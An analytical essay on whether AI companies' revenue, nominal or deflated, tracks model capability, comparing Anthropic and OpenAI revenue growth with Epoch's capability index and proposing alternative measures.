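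In log points, the growth splits into three parts:

deflated growth = growth in customers + growth in tokens per customer + growth in quality per token

Only quality per token is a property of the models. Better models also attract customers and lead them to use more, but so do lower prices, sales campaigns and growing familiarity with AI. Anyone who treats revenue as a measure of capability assumes that better models cause most of the growth in the number of customers, usage per customer and quality per token.

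### The argument for revenue

Revenue seems to avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks. Developers can train a model on problems like those in a test, but customers spending their own money have a strong reason to stop paying when a model fails them. Nobody knows which benchmark score would correspond to a machine that can do most human work, but the size of the world economy gives a rough end point for revenue.

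Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used the yearly wages for jobs that people can do remotely as an end point for AI revenue. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so scaling up gives $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate. Erdil expected growth to slow, and his median estimate was that automating all remote work would take about 20 years. Revenue growth at the two leading developers has since sped up.

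A bolder version of the argument uses Anthropic, whose revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years and reached a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025. If the leading developer will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AI can do most human mental work, continued tenfold growth would put that point between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) shows Anthropic close to the lower figure, in line with that forecast. But the run rate rose 14 percent in October, equivalent to 4.9-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $10 trillion in late 2029 rather than at the end of 2028, though one month's growth is weak evidence for either date.

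The AI Futures Project uses revenue to forecast when AI will be able to replace a leading developer's human programmers. Its August 2026 update fits an exponential curve relating the leading developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined capability score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 index points. The forecasters extend the curve to the revenue they guess a developer would earn when AI replaces its programmers.

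The forecasters also extrapolated two other trends, the length of coding tasks that models can complete and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced the choices. They gave the speed-up method the most weight, partly because it is easier to guess what speed-up would correspond to replacing programmers than what revenue would. The AI Futures Project introduced the revenue method in its August timelines update and published another update in November.

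### Reasons for doubt

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, but companies choose how to count it. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) has since lowered the Axios figure for OpenAI from about $70 billion to $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*). If so, including that revenue raised the figure by about 40 percent.

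A company can also increase its revenue by selling below cost, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this on a large scale. thezvi puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes its $80.7 billion net loss largely to a rise in the value of bonds that convert into its shares.

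Adoption is a more serious problem. You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. For example, suppose a new model could earn its seller $100 billion a year if customers gave it all the work it can do. If they moved 5 percent of that work to it in the first six months and 40 percent by the end of the second year, the seller's annual revenue would grow from $5 billion to $40 billion in 18 months without a better model.

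If each step in capability starts a new curve like this, revenue will keep growing as long as models improve, but with a delay, so some of the revenue growth in 2026 would reflect models from 2025 or earlier. If all AI follows a single curve, growth will slow as the market fills up, even if models keep improving.

The supply of chips matters too:

revenue = computing capacity × share used to serve customers × revenue per unit of that capacity

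In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 (a standard Nvidia AI chip) or equivalent. That amount hadn't grown since ChatGPT appeared, although models had improved dramatically, so revenue had grown only in step with the number of chips. Revenue per chip has probably risen since then. Combined revenue grew more than fourfold in the first ten months of 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of raw AI chip capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Better models could explain the rise, but so could higher profit margins or a shift of chips from training to serving customers. The AI Futures Project notes that its curve omits both margins and the share of chips serving customers, which is partly why it assumes that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

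Competition has the opposite effect, because it lets customers keep more of the value. If a seller's share of the value falls from 20 to 5 percent, the value has to quadruple for revenue to stay the same. Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* show that the price of AI text processing fell 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026.

Falling prices also make the end point uncertain. Erdil's $20 trillion is what employers pay people for remote work today, but AI companies may charge far less for the same work. If AI costs 3 percent as much as human labour, as Redwood Research estimates, it could do all of that work for $600 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn more than a fifth of that. Customers would buy more work at lower prices, so the true end point is probably higher than $600 billion, but it could be anywhere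 in a range spanning more than a factor of ten.

Even very large revenue does not prove general capability. Companies and households spend trillions of dollars a year on engineering, legal and medical advice, and AI that did only those jobs well could earn a great deal while being useless at many others. Models only a little better than today's might reach very large revenue over a decade of steady adoption, but they would struggle to do so in two years, because businesses need time to reorganize their work around a new tool. The speed of revenue growth is therefore better evidence of capability than the amount of revenue.

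Forecasting $10 trillion in revenue by extending the trend is also partly circular. Anthropic almost certainly couldn't reach that revenue by 2028 with today's models, so the forecast assumes much better ones. Anyone who doubts that models will improve that quickly has the same reason to doubt the forecast. Past revenue growth is still evidence of how fast AI has become more useful.

### Revenue growth per 15 points of the ECI

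The historical record allows a test. If the ECI captured what customers pay for, a given rise in the index would bring about the same growth in revenue each time. The growth for every 15 points is:

growth per 15 points = (revenue growth) ^ (15 ÷ rise in the ECI)

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of 4.7-fold in 2025 and 7.5-fold in 2026. At 14 points a year, revenue therefore grew about fivefold for every 15-point rise in ECI in 2025 and ninefold in 2026. The change is steeper when calculated from the highest actual scores at the start and end of each period instead of the trend line.

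| Period | Combined revenue growth | Highest ECI score | Revenue growth per 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1-fold | 126.2 to 142.7 | 2.8-fold |
| 2025 | 4.6-fold | 142.7 to 155.1 | 6.4-fold |
| January to August 2026 | 3.5-fold | 155.1 to 162.5 | 13-fold |

For the same gain in the index, revenue grew far more in 2026 than in 2024. The last row is uncertain because Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals of 153.0 to 157.2 for the score at the start of 2026 and 159.3 to 165.8 for the latest score. If the true rise was 11 points, which is consistent with those intervals, the figure for 2026 would be 5.5-fold, slightly below that for 2025.

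Deflated revenue gives the opposite trend. When deflated by the actual movements of Zhu's index in each period, revenue grew 10.4-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about 6.9-fold in 2026. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, that is about 12-fold per 15 points in 2025 and about eightfold in 2026. An analyst could therefore report that the value of each capability point is rising or falling, depending only on whether they deflate revenue.

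Looking at each company separately helps to explain the rise in the nominal figures. The next table uses each company's own best model.

| Company and period | Revenue growth | Company's highest ECI score | Revenue growth per 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 9-fold | 134.3 to 150.0 | 8-fold |
| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | 7.2-fold | 150.0 to 162.5 | 11-fold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3.8-fold | 142.7 to 155.1 | 5-fold |
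| OpenAI, January to August 2026 | 1.9-fold | 155.1 to 161.7 | 4-fold |

Neither company's revenue per point changed nearly as much as the combined figure. Anthropic began 2026 five points behind OpenAI and gained 12.5 points by June, but the industry's highest score rose only 7.4. Part of the apparent jump in combined revenue per point therefore comes from leaving out the points Anthropic gained while catching up.

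This is the best evidence in the record for revenue as a proxy, since in both periods the company whose models improved more also grew faster. But there are only four observations, and scores and revenue both rise almost every month, so they would probably look related anyway, as nearly any two rising series would. Revenue growth per 15-point gain in score also differs between the companies by a factor of about two. The AI Futures Project's tenfold figure is close to Anthropic's. Using the larger company's revenue at each date, from OpenAI's $5.5 billion at the start of 2025 to Anthropic's $65 billion in July 2026, gives about 6.5-fold growth per 15 points.

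### Adoption, coding agents or a poor index

Wider adoption could explain why revenue grew faster than the index in 2026. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 30, according to Khaleej Times. But if 250 companies each spent only that minimum, they would account for just $25 million of Anthropic's $35 billion in revenue over the year. The number of such customers in the Fortune 500 can't double again, so further growth in revenue from that group has to come mostly from higher spending per customer. Adoption alone also tends to produce a smooth curve, while combined revenue grew in a burst in early 2026 and then slowed.

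You and Bye suggest another explanation, that coding agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They compare this change with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product, and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

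A threshold of this kind would produce a burst of growth followed by a slowdown, and Anthropic's quarterly growth did fall by about two thirds in the third quarter. Its run rate rose only 9 percent in August and September together, then 14 percent in October. thezvi expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's rise fits that so far. But Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September, according to Yeni Şafak, which may explain part of the increase.

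The ECI may also miss what customers value. Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, the same as GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier, and three points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier. If Opus 4.5 set off the boom in coding agents, the index barely measures the ability that mattered to customers. The index also uses one standard S-shaped curve to convert scores on every benchmark into capability points, and a different curve would space the models differently. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the steady gain of 14 points a year may partly reflect changes in the tests.

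The threshold explanation fits the burst in early 2026 best, and adoption probably accounted for much of the growth that followed. Thresholds can make an index misleading, because a small improvement in score can turn an agent that needs constant supervision into one that a programmer can leave alone for an hour. Analysts can recognise such a threshold afterwards, but they could not have predicted this one from the ECI. You and Bye suggest that further thresholds are possible in agents that handle large projects and in office work outside programming. If a model crosses one of them, revenue could jump again without an unusual rise in the index.

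### The circularity of a benchmark-based deflator

Deflated revenue can't settle the disagreement between revenue and the index. Zhu's hedonic index uses benchmark scores to decide how much better each new model is, so the scores enter deflated revenue directly:

deflated growth = nominal growth − change in average log price + β × change in average capability score

Here β is again the market's price for capability. Suppose revenue and list prices stay the same for a year, so customers buy the same number of tokens, while average scores rise by one standard deviation. At the typical β of 0.56 in Zhu's data, deflated revenue rises by 75 percent. It rises by the same amount even if developers achieved the higher scores by training on test questions and customers gained nothing.

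Deflated revenue and the ECI move together partly because both contain benchmark scores. If we use the price index's average fall of 0.51 a year in place of its larger fall in 2025, deflated revenue grew by 2.04 log points that year, of which gains in benchmark scores contributed 0.58. The problem is worse with the fixed-capability price, because benchmark scores determine which models it covers. A 13-fold price decline accounts for more than 60 percent of the resulting deflated growth.

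The circularity is only partial because β comes from market prices. If buyers ignored benchmark scores, more capable models wouldn't cost more, β would be close to zero, and better scores would hardly change the index. How much the circularity distorts the index therefore depends on how closely prices follow scores that buyers shouldn't trust.

Nominal revenue grew 4.6-fold in 2025, and revenue divided by a matched-model index grew 5.0-fold. Neither figure measures capability, but both are calculated without benchmark scores, so an analyst can use them as a check on the benchmarks.

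### Other measures and what they need

*Revenue by model generation.* Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers evidently move to new models quickly, but a company whose revenue never grew could report the same share. Anthropic's newer Opus models also cost less than the older ones, so customers had reason to switch even if they saw little improvement. Customers show that they value the improvement when they switch to a new model that costs more while the old one is still on sale. Measuring this requires monthly revenue for each model, along with release dates and prices. Anthropic must have these figures, but the 80 percent share only summarizes them.

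Open models processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak, so its tokens must have cost at least twice as much on average as those of open models. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Some customers evidently think that lead is worth paying for, although they may also be paying for reliability or privacy.

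A price premium is evidence of greater capability only if buyers pay it, because sellers can change list prices at will. GPT-5.6 Sol cost five times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna at launch in July and about 18 times as much after OpenAI's summer price cuts, though neither model had changed. Even then, the premium reflects the best model's lead over its rivals, so if every model improved equally, it could stay the same while all of them became far more capable.

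To remove the effect of new users, an analyst could track spending per user among the same customers over several years. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on AI for 500 employees one year and $600,000 for 2,000 employees the next. Its total spending has grown sixfold, but spending per user has grown only 1.5-fold, from $200 to $300. The analyst would need records of each customer's spending and how many of its employees actually use the product. A corporate spending platform such as Ramp could supply the spending but probably not the number of users. Lower prices and users' growing skill would still affect the result, so this measure doesn't isolate the effect of better models.

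The number of tasks completed at a fixed price comes closest to measuring capability. An analyst sets a budget, say $10, and counts how many tasks from a fixed list of real work a model finishes to a standard the customer accepts. New customers don't affect the count. This measure needs a stable set of tasks that developers can't train on, records of every failed attempt, and people to judge the results. A small or easily leaked set of tasks would have the same problems as other benchmarks.

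The AI Futures Project prefers programmers' speed-up from AI to revenue. That speed-up is similar to this measure but covers a single occupation, and the range of estimates shows how hard such measurement is. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average speed-up of fourfold. A METR study gave 1.04- to 1.2-fold, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. One of the project's forecasters put his median estimate at twofold. For now, the price premium and revenue by model generation are more practical, because sellers and marketplaces already collect the data.

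### Nominal revenue, deflated revenue or neither

Two thought experiments can show which revenue figure, if any, suits a question. In the first, twice as many customers buy the same model at the same price. If the right answer to the question wouldn't change, no revenue figure can answer it. If the answer would double, the second experiment helps choose between nominal and deflated revenue. In this one, every price halves and customers use exactly as much as before. Nominal revenue is the right figure if the answer would halve too, and deflated revenue is the right one if the answer would stay the same.

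| Question | Twice the customers, same model | Half the price, same use | Figure to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic pay for the computing it has ordered? | Ability to pay doubles | Ability to pay halves | Nominal revenue |
| How much work do customers get from AI? | Work doubles | No change | Deflated revenue |
| How capable are the models? | No change | No change | Neither |

Companies pay their bills in current dollars, so adjusting revenue for quality would mislead anyone judging whether a company can pay them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is an average of more than $100 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $81 billion in October. Nominal revenue also suits comparisons with world output or Erdil's $20 trillion,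 since those figures are in current dollars too. It can also help predict capability, since revenue pays for the computing that produces better models, as You and Bye note.

Deflated revenue suits questions about volume, provided that the price index covers the same months and the same kinds of customer.

Completed tasks at a fixed price would be the best evidence of capability, with nominal revenue as an outside check on benchmarks. If scores rise quickly for a year or more and revenue barely changes, customers may not be getting the improvement the scores suggest. If revenue jumps while scores rise at their usual pace, an analyst should first look for a change in accounting, prices or product mix, and then for an ability the benchmarks don't test.
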